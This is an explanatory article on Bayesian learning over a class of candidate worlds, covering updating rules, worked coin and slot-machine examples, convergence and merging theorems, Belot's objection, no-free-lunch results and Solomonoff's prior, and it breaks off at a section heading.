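# Learning about the world by Bayesian updating over a class of models

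## Candidate worlds, prior probabilities and updating

Bayesian learning is a mathematical account of how to learn about a world one is unsure of. An agent starts with a list of ways the world might be, assigns each a probability, and updates those probabilities as it makes observations. Statisticians use it to analyse data, philosophers to say what rational belief requires, economists to model players in games, and AI researchers to define an ideal learner.

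Bayesian updating is named after Thomas Bayes, a clergyman whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the idea into a system and applied it to astronomy, population figures and the law. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently gave it its modern form, in which a probability measures how strongly an agent believes something. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Mary believes the coin is fair, so her probability of heads is 0.5.

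### The parts

A *world*, or environment, is a complete rule for producing observations. Given everything that has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation. Examples include "this coin lands heads half the time, whatever came before" and a weather model that uses the record of every day up to today to calculate the chance of rain tomorrow. A world can involve chance, but it must specify every probability, so the hunch that a coin is "a bit off" becomes a world only once someone states how far off.

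The *model class*, or hypothesis class, is the set of worlds to which the agent gives any probability. The *prior* is the set of those probabilities before an observation, and they add up to 1. The class can be infinite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which covers the ideal learner, allows any class whose members can be numbered in a list, provided that each has a prior above zero. Statisticians more often work with a continuous range, such as every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 1. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the rules for that case, where integrals replace sums but the logic is the same.

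Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors*, distinguish two kinds of probability that beginners often confuse. The first is the probability of the data within a world, such as the 0.9 probability of heads if the coin is the heavily bent one. The second is the probability of the world itself, such as the probability that this coin is the heavily bent one. Only the second kind changes as the agent learns.

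Bayes' rule is the recipe for the change. When an observation arrives, the agent takes each world's probability (its weight) and multiplies it by the probability that the observation had under that world. Statisticians call this multiplier the *likelihood*. The products no longer add up to 1, so the agent divides them all by their total:

new weight of a world = (old weight × likelihood) ÷ (sum of old weight × likelihood over all worlds)

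The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

The divisor in that formula is the probability that the agent, unsure which world is the true one, gave to the observation beforehand. The agent predicts with the *mixture*, the average of all the worlds in the class, weighted by their current probabilities. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which builds a working agent on this plan, notes that a mixture of worlds is itself a world, because it turns a history into probabilities for what comes next.

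### Three coins

A coin's probability of heads is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.2. The agent has no reason to favour any of these values, so it gives each a prior of one third. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails.

| | Weight of 0.5 coin | Weight of 0.8 coin | Weight of 0.2 coin | Mixture's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| After heads | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
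| After heads, heads | 0.269 | 0.688 | 0.043 | 0.69 |
| After heads, heads, tails | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.112 | 0.60 |

The last row can also be calculated in one step from the whole sequence, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 with the fair coin, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 with the heads-heavy one, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 with the tails-heavy one. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and dividing each probability by their sum, 0.285, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.44, 0.45 and 0.11. The probability of heads on the fourth toss is then 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.2, or about 0.60.

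In the table, the fair coin's weight doesn't change after the first heads because the fair coin and the mixture both gave heads a probability of 0.5. A world gains weight only when it gave the outcome a higher probability than the mixture did. The final forecast of 0.60 matches none of the three coins. Each coin has a fixed probability of heads, so all of the learning is in how the mixture's forecast depends on past flips, moving from 0.50 to 0.62 to 0.69 and then down to 0.60.

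The order of the tosses does not affect the posterior here, because the tosses are independent under every candidate. Tails, heads, heads would lead to the same posterior. The order would matter if the class included worlds with memory, such as a coin that alternates between heads and tails.

When priors are unequal, the hypothesis that best fits the data may not be the most probable. Orloff and Bloom imagine a drawer with five coins: two are fair, two land heads 60% of the time and one lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. The 90% coin fits that result best, but the 60% type is now the most probable at 0.39. Its probability fell slightly, from 0.40, because its 0.6 chance of heads is just below the mixture's 0.62. The 90% coin becomes the most probable, at 0.40, only after a second heads.

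Odds make it easiest to see how the prior and the data combine. The posterior odds of two hypotheses equal the ratio of their priors multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, called the Bayes factor. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) applies this to Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue that affects about one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems occur in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, so finding them multiplies the odds of the disease by ten. Even with this strong evidence, the probability of the disease is only 0.00066, or roughly one in 1,500.

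Philosophers usually present the same rule, which they call conditionalization, as a way of eliminating possibilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent who learns some piece of evidence sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scales the rest up by a common factor. The coin calculation fits this description if each possibility is a coin together with a full run of tosses. Reweighting also reduces to elimination when the worlds are deterministic, because each likelihood is then either 0 or 1 and a single wrong prediction rules out a world permanently. When the worlds involve chance, a surprising observation lowers a world's weight without eliminating it.

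Because updating multiplies each world's weight, a world with zero weight stays at zero whatever the agent later sees.

### Adding actions

Most learners, unlike someone watching coin tosses, take actions that affect what they see next. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the standard way to model this. At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. The *history* is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. For a robot, the actions might be motor movements and network messages, the observations camera data, and the reward a signal from a human supervisor.

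A world now takes the latest action as well as the history, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every possible history, either the agent's next action or a probability for each possible action.

The agent updates by multiplying each world's weight by how probable its observations were in that world, given its actions, and then rescaling the weights. The agent's choice of action is not evidence about which world it is in. The action's probability comes from the agent's policy and is the same in every candidate world, so it cancels in the rescaling.

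The agent must now also choose actions. Leike defines the value of a policy in a given world as the expected total reward from following it there. Later rewards count for less, so that an infinite sum stays finite. Because the agent does not know which world it is in, it evaluates policies in the mixture, where a policy's value is the average of its values in the candidate worlds, weighted by the posterior. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in the mixture.

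A Bayes-optimal agent takes into account how the information from one action can improve later ones. Suppose an agent faces two slot machines, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The agent knows that the left one pays 55% of the time. The right one pays either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent considers those two worlds equally likely, so its expected payout is 0.5. With only one pull, the Bayes-optimal choice is the left machine. With two, it is to start on the right. If the right machine pays, the probability of the 80% world rises to 0.8 and the expected payout of a second pull rises to 0.68, so the agent stays. If it pays nothing, the agent switches to the left machine, with its expected payout of 0.55. The expected total is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.68) + (0.5 × 0.55) = 1.115, compared with 1.10 for two pulls on the left. Starting on the right lowers the expected payout of the first pull by 0.05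 but raises that of the second by 0.065, so the agent explores without any separate reward for doing so.

"Optimal" here means optimal in the agent's own estimation. If the right-hand machine is the stingy one, the agent would have done better never to try it. The set-up also places the agent outside the world, interacting with it only through actions and observations. Leike points out that this is accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the physical world, which are part of the environment they are learning about.

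### Norm, description and tool

People make quite different claims with this machinery, and an objection that sinks one of them can leave the others afloat.

Many philosophers hold that an ideally rational agent would have beliefs that obey the laws of probability and would revise them by conditioning. Critics object that nobody can meet this norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of its demands, including probabilities exact to infinitely many digits and complete certainty about every truth of logic. Defenders reply that an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody can meet it. The norm also leaves the choice of prior largely open. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, typically that the agent spread its probability evenly unless it has a reason not to, which is how the three coins got a third each.

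Psychologists and neuroscientists make the descriptive claim that real minds, or parts of them, roughly follow Bayesian rules. The behaviour of actual people does count as evidence about this claim. From the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected cases in which people broke the rules. In one, people who had just seen a randomly chosen number shifted their estimates of an unrelated quantity towards it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how the descriptive programme later recovered, partly through the idea that a subsystem such as vision may follow Bayesian rules even when the person as a whole does not.

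A working statistician can treat this picture simply as a tool. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used Bayesian methods against the Enigma cipher, and searchers used a Bayesian analysis to locate the wreckage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Neither success depended on a theory of rationality. Sosa and colleagues call the statistician's models "inevitably approximations of reality". This attitude is sensible but slightly awkward, because if the statistician knows that every candidate is false, it is hard to say what a posterior of 0.45 on one of them is a probability of.

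### Why update this way?

The older argument for conditioning appeals to bets. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its denial 0.30 should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so that person loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. David Lewis extended the idea to learning. If an agent plans to update in any way other than conditioning, there is a pair of choices, one before the evidence and one after, that will leave it worse off than it could have been, whatever happens.

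The newer argument concerns the accuracy of the agent's probabilities, meaning how close they are to the truth, rather than money. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove that, under certain conditions on how accuracy is scored, conditioning is the only rule that maximises the agent's expected score. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) replaces the expectation with a guarantee that, for any prior and updating plan that together violate the rule, some other pair is more accurate overall whatever happens.

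*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) sets out the assumptions behind these arguments: the agent learns its evidence with certainty, the evidence comes from a fixed set of mutually exclusive possibilities, and the agent already had an opinion about each of them. The standard versions also assume that the agent's plan allows just one response to each piece of evidence, which Pettigrew considers unmotivated. Even under these assumptions, the arguments establish only that the posterior fits the prior, and an agent can condition perfectly while starting from a very bad prior.

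A puzzle from MIT OpenCourseWare shows how much the forecast depends on that starting point. The candidates are coins with heads probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, all equally likely, and five tosses produce a single head. The mixture then gives a probability of 0.53 for heads on the next toss. If the coin is one of those three, this is the right answer, and the run of tails was bad luck. But if the coin actually lands heads one time in five, the forecast will never drop below one half, however many tails follow, because no candidate has a heads probability below 0.5. Bayesian agents typically "only function well if the true environment is in their hypothesis class", according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015).

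## What is guaranteed when the true world is in the class

The learner in the last puzzle failed because its list did not include the actual coin. *Realizability* rules this out by requiring that the true world, μ, belongs to the model class and has a prior weight, w(μ), above zero. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a class containing only a 0.79 coin and a 0.81 coin fails the condition, however well either would do in practice. But the weight can be tiny, and the agent does not need to know which member is the true one.

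Game theorists say that a prior with this property has a *grain of truth*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, points out that the condition is harder to meet in games. In machine learning, realizability may be unrealistic, but one can usually assume it without contradiction, whereas assuming it for players who are all predicting one another can lead to a contradiction.

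### A limit on total loss

Most of the guarantees come from one line of arithmetic. The mixture is a weighted sum over worlds, and no term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. For any sequence of observations x, and any world ν in the class with prior weight w,

mixture's probability of x ≥ w × ν's probability of x

To see what this means for forecasts, take logarithms. The *log loss* of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a forecast of one half costs 1 bit, a forecast of one quarter costs 2, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. Probabilities multiply along a sequence and logarithms turn products into sums, so a forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. The inequality becomes

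total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of ν + log(1/w)

If a world starts with a weight of 1/1000, the agent's total log loss over its whole life can therefore exceed the loss from using that world's predictions by at most log₂(1000), or about 10 bits. Forecasting ten coin tosses at 50% gives a loss of 10 bits. A starting weight of one in a million raises the limit only to about 20 bits.

Bayes' rule also implies that the gap at any moment is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which ν's weight has grown. In the three-coin example, the weight of the 0.8 coin rose from 0.333 to 0.449 after heads, heads, tails. The mixture's total loss was 3.40 bits and the coin's was 2.97, and the difference of 0.43 is log₂(0.449 ÷ 0.333). Because a weight can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed log₂(3), or 1.58 bits. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the worlds as experts and the weights as trust.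 An expert who keeps predicting better than the agent gains trust, until the agent is copying that expert.

This derivation assumes nothing about the true world. The bound compares the agent with each member of the class on any data, including data from a source that no member resembles. But predicting almost as well as the best member is little use when every member predicts badly. In the puzzle, where the real coin landed heads one time in five, the mixture never falls more than 1.58 bits behind the fair coin, the best of the three candidates. But the fair coin itself falls behind the true probabilities by an average of 0.28 bits per toss, or about 280 bits after a thousand tosses.

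With realizability, the true world μ is one of the experts, so the agent can't fall far behind the truth either. When μ generates the data, the mixture's expected extra loss is the KL divergence of the mixture from μ, and the bound keeps the total at or below ln(1/w(μ)), however long the sequence. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* uses this to limit the errors in the forecasts. At each step, the sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is at most that step's expected extra loss, measured with natural logarithms. The expected total of these squared errors over an infinite future is therefore at most ln(1/w(μ)), so the expected squared error at each step must shrink towards zero.

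If each observation has two possible outcomes, like a coin flip, and the true world has a prior weight of 1/1000, the limit is ln(1000), or about 6.9. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the sum (0.01 for heads and 0.01 for tails), so the agent should expect to be off by more than 0.1 at most about 345 times in total. The bound doesn't specify when these errors occur. If two candidate worlds agree for the first million steps and then differ, the agent will make its mistakes after step one million.

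Suppose an agent considers 1,000 deterministic worlds equally likely, and one of them is true. Each world fixes every observation in advance, so an observation rules out every world that predicted something else. Whenever the agent observes something to which it gave a probability of less than half, it rules out more than half of the remaining worlds. This can happen at most nine times, because ten such observations would leave less than one world, and the true world is never ruled out.

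These guarantees don't require the observations to be independent or the world to behave tomorrow as it did yesterday. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) makes this explicit because many results in statistics do need such assumptions. The world can change its rules every leap year or, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* emphasises, contain other agents who are learning, provided that some member of the class has exactly those changes built in.

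### Merging

The limit on squared errors concerns the next observation. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger theorem about forecasts of the entire future. They measured the disagreement between two forecasters by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. The event could be "heads on the next toss" or "heads on exactly half of all tosses in the long run". The theorem requires *absolute continuity*, which means that any event with a positive probability in the true world also has a positive probability for the agent. Then, with probability 1 in the true world, the distance between the agent's probabilities and the true ones, both conditional on the observations so far, shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

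Realizability guarantees absolute continuity, because the mixture gives every event at least w times its true probability. If the true world gives some event a positive probability and the agent gives it zero, updating will never raise the agent's probability above zero, and the disagreement can last forever. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary.

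When the agent takes actions, both sets of forecasts concern the history that its own policy produces. The agent's forecasts can merge with the true ones along that history and still be wrong about what would happen under courses of action it never tries.

The theorem also applies to two agents with different priors. Subjective Bayesians usually answer the charge that their rationality is a matter of taste by saying that shared evidence will bring such agents to agree. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, states that this requires the two agents to give probability zero to exactly the same events. In a chapter written with Rush Stewart, he argues that there is no good reason to think that real people meet this condition, or that they ought to. If it fails even mildly, two agents can polarise while watching the same infinite stream of evidence.

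An agent's predictions can also merge with the truth without averaging over worlds. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) shows this for an agent that predicts using only the world with the highest posterior, provided the class is countable and contains the true world. The proof is much harder than the one for the mixture.

There is no guarantee of how soon merging will happen. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, distinguishes *uniform* from *pointwise* convergence. Under uniform convergence, some fixed amount of evidence is enough in every possible world. Merging is closer to pointwise convergence, where the amount needed can differ from world to world, so an agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't tell whether it has seen enough.

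### Predicting well without knowing which world it is

An agent's forecasts can become perfect without the agent ever finding out which world it is in. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives the example of a coin that is a nickel, a dime or a quarter and lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time. An agent who hears only the results of the tosses soon learns the bias. But the relative weights of a nickel, a dime and a quarter with that bias never change, because all three give every sequence of tosses the same probability. This doesn't harm the agent's forecasts, though it matters to anyone who wants to know the coin's value. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* sets identification aside as a separate aim.

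Two worlds can also make different forecasts even though no amount of data would tell them apart with certainty. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 on every toss. Another has probability 0.75 on the first toss and 0.625 on the second, and its gap from 0.5 keeps halving with each toss. The later tosses carry so little information that even an infinite record doesn't settle which coin produced it. The agent's posterior probability for each coin converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, but by then the two coins give almost the same predictions.

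Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949 gives conditions under which the agent does identify the truth. In the usual statistical version, the true parameter, such as a coin's bias, is drawn at random from the agent's own prior. The observations are independent draws from a distribution that depends on the parameter, and different parameters give different distributions. With probability 1, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter as observations accumulate. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) proves this under very general conditions.

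This version does need observations that are independent and identically distributed. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which they are independent but not identically distributed, and the conclusion fails. Philosophers more often use a 1937 result by Paul Lévy, which needs neither assumption. As Zaffora Blando explains in *Pride and Probability* (2024), the result applies to any yes-or-no question that the complete infinite sequence of observations would answer. With probability 1, the agent's probability for "yes" will converge to 1 if the answer is yes and to 0 if it is no.

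In Doob's and Lévy's theorems, that last "probability 1" is measured by the agent's own prior. Merging happened with probability 1 in the true world, whereas these theorems allow failure in any set of worlds to which the prior gives probability zero. They also don't describe that set, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls a major drawback. Belot imagines someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three. This person satisfies Doob's theorem but will learn the truth only if the coin does have that bias.

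If the class is a list of worlds that each have positive weight, the loophole disappears, because a set with zero probability can't contain any of them. It remains when the candidates form a continuous range.

### A continuous range of worlds

Suppose an agent considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability is spread over a continuum, so each single value, including the true one, has probability zero. Strict realizability therefore fails, and log(1/w) is infinite. Yet most statisticians would call this a textbook case of a model that includes the truth.

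The mixture's forecasts still become accurate. After h heads in n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. With 30 heads in 100 tosses, this is 31/102, or about 0.304. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time, the observed frequency tends to 0.3, and so does the forecast.

A different bound still holds for the uniform mixture. Let K be the number of sequences of n tosses that contain h heads. The mixture gives each of them a probability of 1 ÷ ((n + 1) × K). A coin with a fixed bias gives all K sequences the same probability, which can't exceed 1/K because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The mixture's probability is therefore at least 1/(n + 1) times the best coin's, so it trails every coin by at most log₂(n + 1) bits. That is about 10 bits after a thousand tosses and 20 after a million. The bound keeps growing,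 but so slowly that the extra loss per toss relative to the best coin falls to zero.

Merging in Blackwell and Dubins's sense fails here. The event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.3 has probability 1 in the true world, but the coin-watcher assigns it probability 0 after any finite number of tosses, so the total variation distance stays at its maximum. Game theorists call convergence in total variation *strong merging*. The coin-watcher achieves only *weak merging*, in which the forecasts converge for the next observation, or for any fixed number of observations ahead. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) uses one-step-ahead forecasts throughout. An agent that discounts distant rewards loses little if it achieves only weak merging, because no payoff it cares about depends on a frequency in the infinite limit.

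Larger classes can be harder than the coin. In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) considers a forecaster that knows only that the true world lies in some class, which can be of any size. He proves that some mixture of members that can be numbered in a list always matches the best achievable worst-case average log loss in the long run. For some classes, though, the best achievable loss is no better than guessing. The result also depends on the true world being in the class. When it isn't, every mixture can do worse than some other forecaster.

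### Open-looking priors that fail

David Freedman proved in 1963 that an agent learning about a process with a finite number of possible outcomes, such as a coin toss or die roll, will learn the truth as long as its prior covers everything. The posterior converges on the true chances if and only if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them, meaning every set that contains all the worlds sufficiently close to the true one.

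Freedman also proved that the rule fails when the number of possible outcomes is infinite, as with a count that could be 0, 1, 2 and so on. For any two hypotheses about the chances, A and B, there is a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of A, but updating it on data generated by A leads to certainty in B. Belot, who surveys these results for philosophers, includes a more damaging one from 1965. In a sense of "typical" explained below, the typical prior covers the whole space of hypotheses, yet updating it doesn't lead to the truth when a typical hypothesis is true. Freedman described a family of priors that always lead to the truth in this problem, but an agent would have to choose one deliberately.

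Accurate evidence can drive an open-minded agent away from the truth because weights depend on log loss, and a world can be close to the true one yet occasionally incur a very large loss. Such a world assigns nearly the right probability to each outcome but makes certain rare outcomes far rarer than they are. When one of those outcomes occurs, the loss can cancel everything the world had gained from hundreds of good forecasts. A prior can cover the neighbourhood of A entirely with worlds that have this defect.

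The remedy is to measure a world's closeness to the truth by KL divergence, which is the expected extra loss per observation from predicting with that world instead of the truth. Suppose the prior gives total weight w to worlds whose divergence is at most ε. By the same reasoning as before, the mixture's expected extra loss after n observations is at most log(1/w) + nε. If the prior gives positive weight to such worlds for every ε > 0, the expected extra loss, averaged over observations, tends to zero. Lorraine Schwartz used a condition of this kind in 1965 to prove that posteriors converge.

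Freedman designed his priors to fail, but in 1986 he and Persi Diaconis found a failure in a much more ordinary problem, estimating a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors are symmetric but otherwise of unknown shape. They gave the quantity a bell-curve prior and the shape of the errors a variant of a standard prior. For some well-behaved error distributions, the estimate swings forever between two wrong values.

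### Belot's objection

Clark Glymour complained in 1980 that the convergence theorems show only that Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, which is different from showing that they will. John Earman later called the results "narcissistic", since the agent's own prior decides what counts as almost sure. Belot turns this complaint into a charge of arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His agent watches a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, that is, whether it repeats one block of digits for ever. No finite number of digits can settle the question. The argument has four premises:

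1. Whatever its prior, a Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to its opinion on this question converging to the truth. This is Lévy's theorem.
2. A reasonable prior is open-minded here. After any finite run of digits, some continuation would bring the probability of "periodic" to at least one half, and some other continuation would bring it below one half.
3. For any open-minded prior, the sequences on which the agent changes its mind for ever are typical.
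4. An agent that can work this out ought to be free to give its own failure some probability.

Since the first premise rules out what the fourth demands, Belot concludes that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable modesty.

"Typical" in the third premise is a term from topology that can be explained with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a finite block of digits. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always force the result into it. To build a sequence that defeats the agent, the second player uses every turn to add digits that raise the probability of "periodic" to one half, then digits that lower it again. The second premise ensures that such digits always exist.

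Belot grants that no method could do better on this question. He objects that only the Bayesian has to be certain of succeeding. Banning open-minded priors would not help either. Every Bayesian who forecasts the probability of snow each day is certain that, in the long run, their average forecast will match the frequency of snow, both on the days when they think snow likely and on the days when they don't. All of these forecasters are wrong on typical sequences of weather, whether their priors are open-minded or not.

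Simon Huttegger replies, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), that the worry mostly goes away if we consider a very large but finite number of observations. Real inquirers never see a completed infinite sequence. For them, Lévy's theorem implies only that, for any margin of error, there is a number of observations after which the agent is nearly certain to be within that margin of the truth. This leaves room for doubt at every stage that anyone will reach. The drawback, as Zaffora Blando describes Huttegger's proposal, is that its framework no longer draws distinctions that only infinitely many observations could reveal. Someone who thinks it is a plain matter of fact whether a sequence is periodic may not accept that.

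Adam Elga would change the probability theory instead. The convergence theorems rely on *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. If the rule covers only finite lists, an agent can coherently give some probability to never converging, which is the modesty that Belot wanted. But Gong and colleagues show that the probabilities of Elga's modest agents can be deceptive, meaning that they converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

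The fourth premise is the weakest, because it treats topological typicality as a reason for doubt. As Zaffora Blando notes, sequences in which the frequency of heads settles at one half are topologically atypical, even though a fair coin produces one with probability 1. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* calls Belot's conditions self-defeating because they require extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. An agent guided by typicality would have to be sure that a coin's frequency of heads never settles down, which is hardly modest. Whether typicality conflicts with probability also depends on the question. Zaffora Blando proves that for several natural classes of question, roughly those whose answers finite data can approximate well, convergence is topologically typical too. Among sufficiently complex questions, there are always some for which it isn't.

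Glymour's original complaint still stands, and there are several ways to respond to it. Nielsen works out when a Bayesian's probabilities are sure to converge, not just with probability one. This happens only if the propositions the agent learns never have arbitrarily small prior probabilities, and a long run of coin tosses already breaks that condition. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) replaces the agent's prior with a gambler. It gives an explicit betting strategy for testing two forecasters. Unless their predictions converge, the strategy discredits at least one of them by winning money against that forecaster's predictions.

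Lin, building on Freedman's work, proposes using convergence to choose the prior. Under this proposal, a prior is acceptable only if it has a high chance of leading to the truth in every world that the agent's background assumptions allow, including worlds to which the prior gives no probability. In some curve-fitting problems, this requirement implies a version of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

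## How wide the class of candidate worlds can be

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners require the true world to be in the model class. One might try to meet this requirement by making the class large enough to include every possible world.

### A prior that favours nothing

Suppose an agent is about to see 20 bits. To avoid ruling anything out, it considers all 1,048,576 possible sequences equally likely. The first 19 bits are all 0. Two equally likely sequences remain, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so the agent's probability for another 0 is one half. It was one half at every earlier step too, because half of the remaining sequences always continue with a 0 and half with a 1.

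The true sequence was in the class, so realizability holds here. But its prior weight was only 2⁻²⁰, so the log(1/w) bound on the agent's extra loss is 20 bits, which is what an agent would lose by guessing 50% every time.

The uniform distribution over bits is the same as a fair coin, as Leike notes. An agent that tries to have no opinion therefore makes the same forecasts as one that is certain the bits come from coin tosses. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for the last 1,000 years. Under a uniform prior over its possible colours, green is just as likely as blue tomorrow.

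The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, extend this point to all learning methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the last. This holds both for a method that predicts a good bowl after two bad ones and for a method that predicts a third bad one. If the eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

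Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that his conclusion depends on a uniform distribution over histories, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. A uniform prior puts almost all its weight on sequences that nobody could predict, because nearly all long sequences are patternless. A formula in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that at most one string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself.

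Some no-free-lunch results don't use an average. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves that any rule for guessing the next bit eventually stops making mistakes on only countably many infinite sequences, so it fails on uncountably many. The paper also proves similar results for probabilistic forecasts.

A learner therefore has to favour some worlds over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't find this troubling, because many standard algorithms take a model as input along with the data and provably make good use of whichever model the user supplies. A more ambitious response is to look for a single bias that suits every world with any pattern in it.

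### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours worlds with short descriptions but still includes every world that a computer could simulate. Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. The construction uses a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. This one reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, without ever going back to change it. The prior comes from running it on random programs:

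1. Whenever the machine is ready to read another bit of its program, toss a fair coin to supply one.
2. Let the machine run and write its output.
3. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x.

A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and each extra bit halves the probability. Counting each program only up to the bit at which x is complete,

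M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x), as in any other Bayesian update.

Suppose the agent has seen 873,412 bits, all of them 1s. A program that prints 1s forever can be very short. A program that prints 873,412 1s and then a 0 has to encode that number, which takes about 20 more bits, so its weight is about a million times smaller. The agent is therefore almost certain that the next bit is a 1, whereas under the uniform prior the probability would still be one half.

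The class also includes worlds that involve chance. For example, the first bits of a program can describe a weather model and instruct the machine to use the random bits that follow to determine the model's chance events.

One can also write this prior as an ordinary mixture in which a world's weight w is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the world's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program for it. Since log₂(1/w) is then about K, the agent's total extra loss in a world with a 10,000-bit program is at most about 10,000 bits, even over an infinite future. A bound like this holds for every *computable* world, meaning one whose probabilities some program can calculate to any desired accuracy.

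That guarantee does not extend to uncomputable worlds, even deterministic ones. Let Ω be the probability that a random program halts. Its binary digits form a fixed sequence that no program can print, and *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) proves that Solomonoff's predictor fails on it.

Solomonoff's prior offers only a limited way around the no-free-lunch theorems. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if classification problems follow this prior, some algorithm does better than chance, but they call the result "extremely weak". A preference for simplicity also needs suitable data. In one of their examples, the task is to label the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the string's first bit. The first eight labels are all 0, so a learner that sees only those and prefers the simplest rule that fits will choose "always 0" and mislabel every remaining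 string.

### Why nobody can compute it

Calculating M(x) exactly requires finding every program whose output begins with x. One can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add a program's weight to the total when it prints x. The total only goes up, and it approaches M(x). But a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x or may run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which. So one can never know how much further the total will rise.

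Forecasts are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such totals and can rise or fall as those totals rise. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the next approximation isn't guaranteed to be better than the current one.

Programs can print some bits and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the next bit being 0 and being 1 can add up to less than 1. Rescaling fixes this, but Sterkenburg notes that the rescaled probabilities are no easier to compute.

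Defenders of Solomonoff's prior treat it as an ideal that practical methods approximate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that any useful computable approach to induction approximates Solomonoff's in some way. Sterkenburg thinks this is true but uninformative, because for any computable method one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation. Every computable approximation also loses the property that made the original attractive, its ability to eventually learn every computable world.

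### The choice of machine

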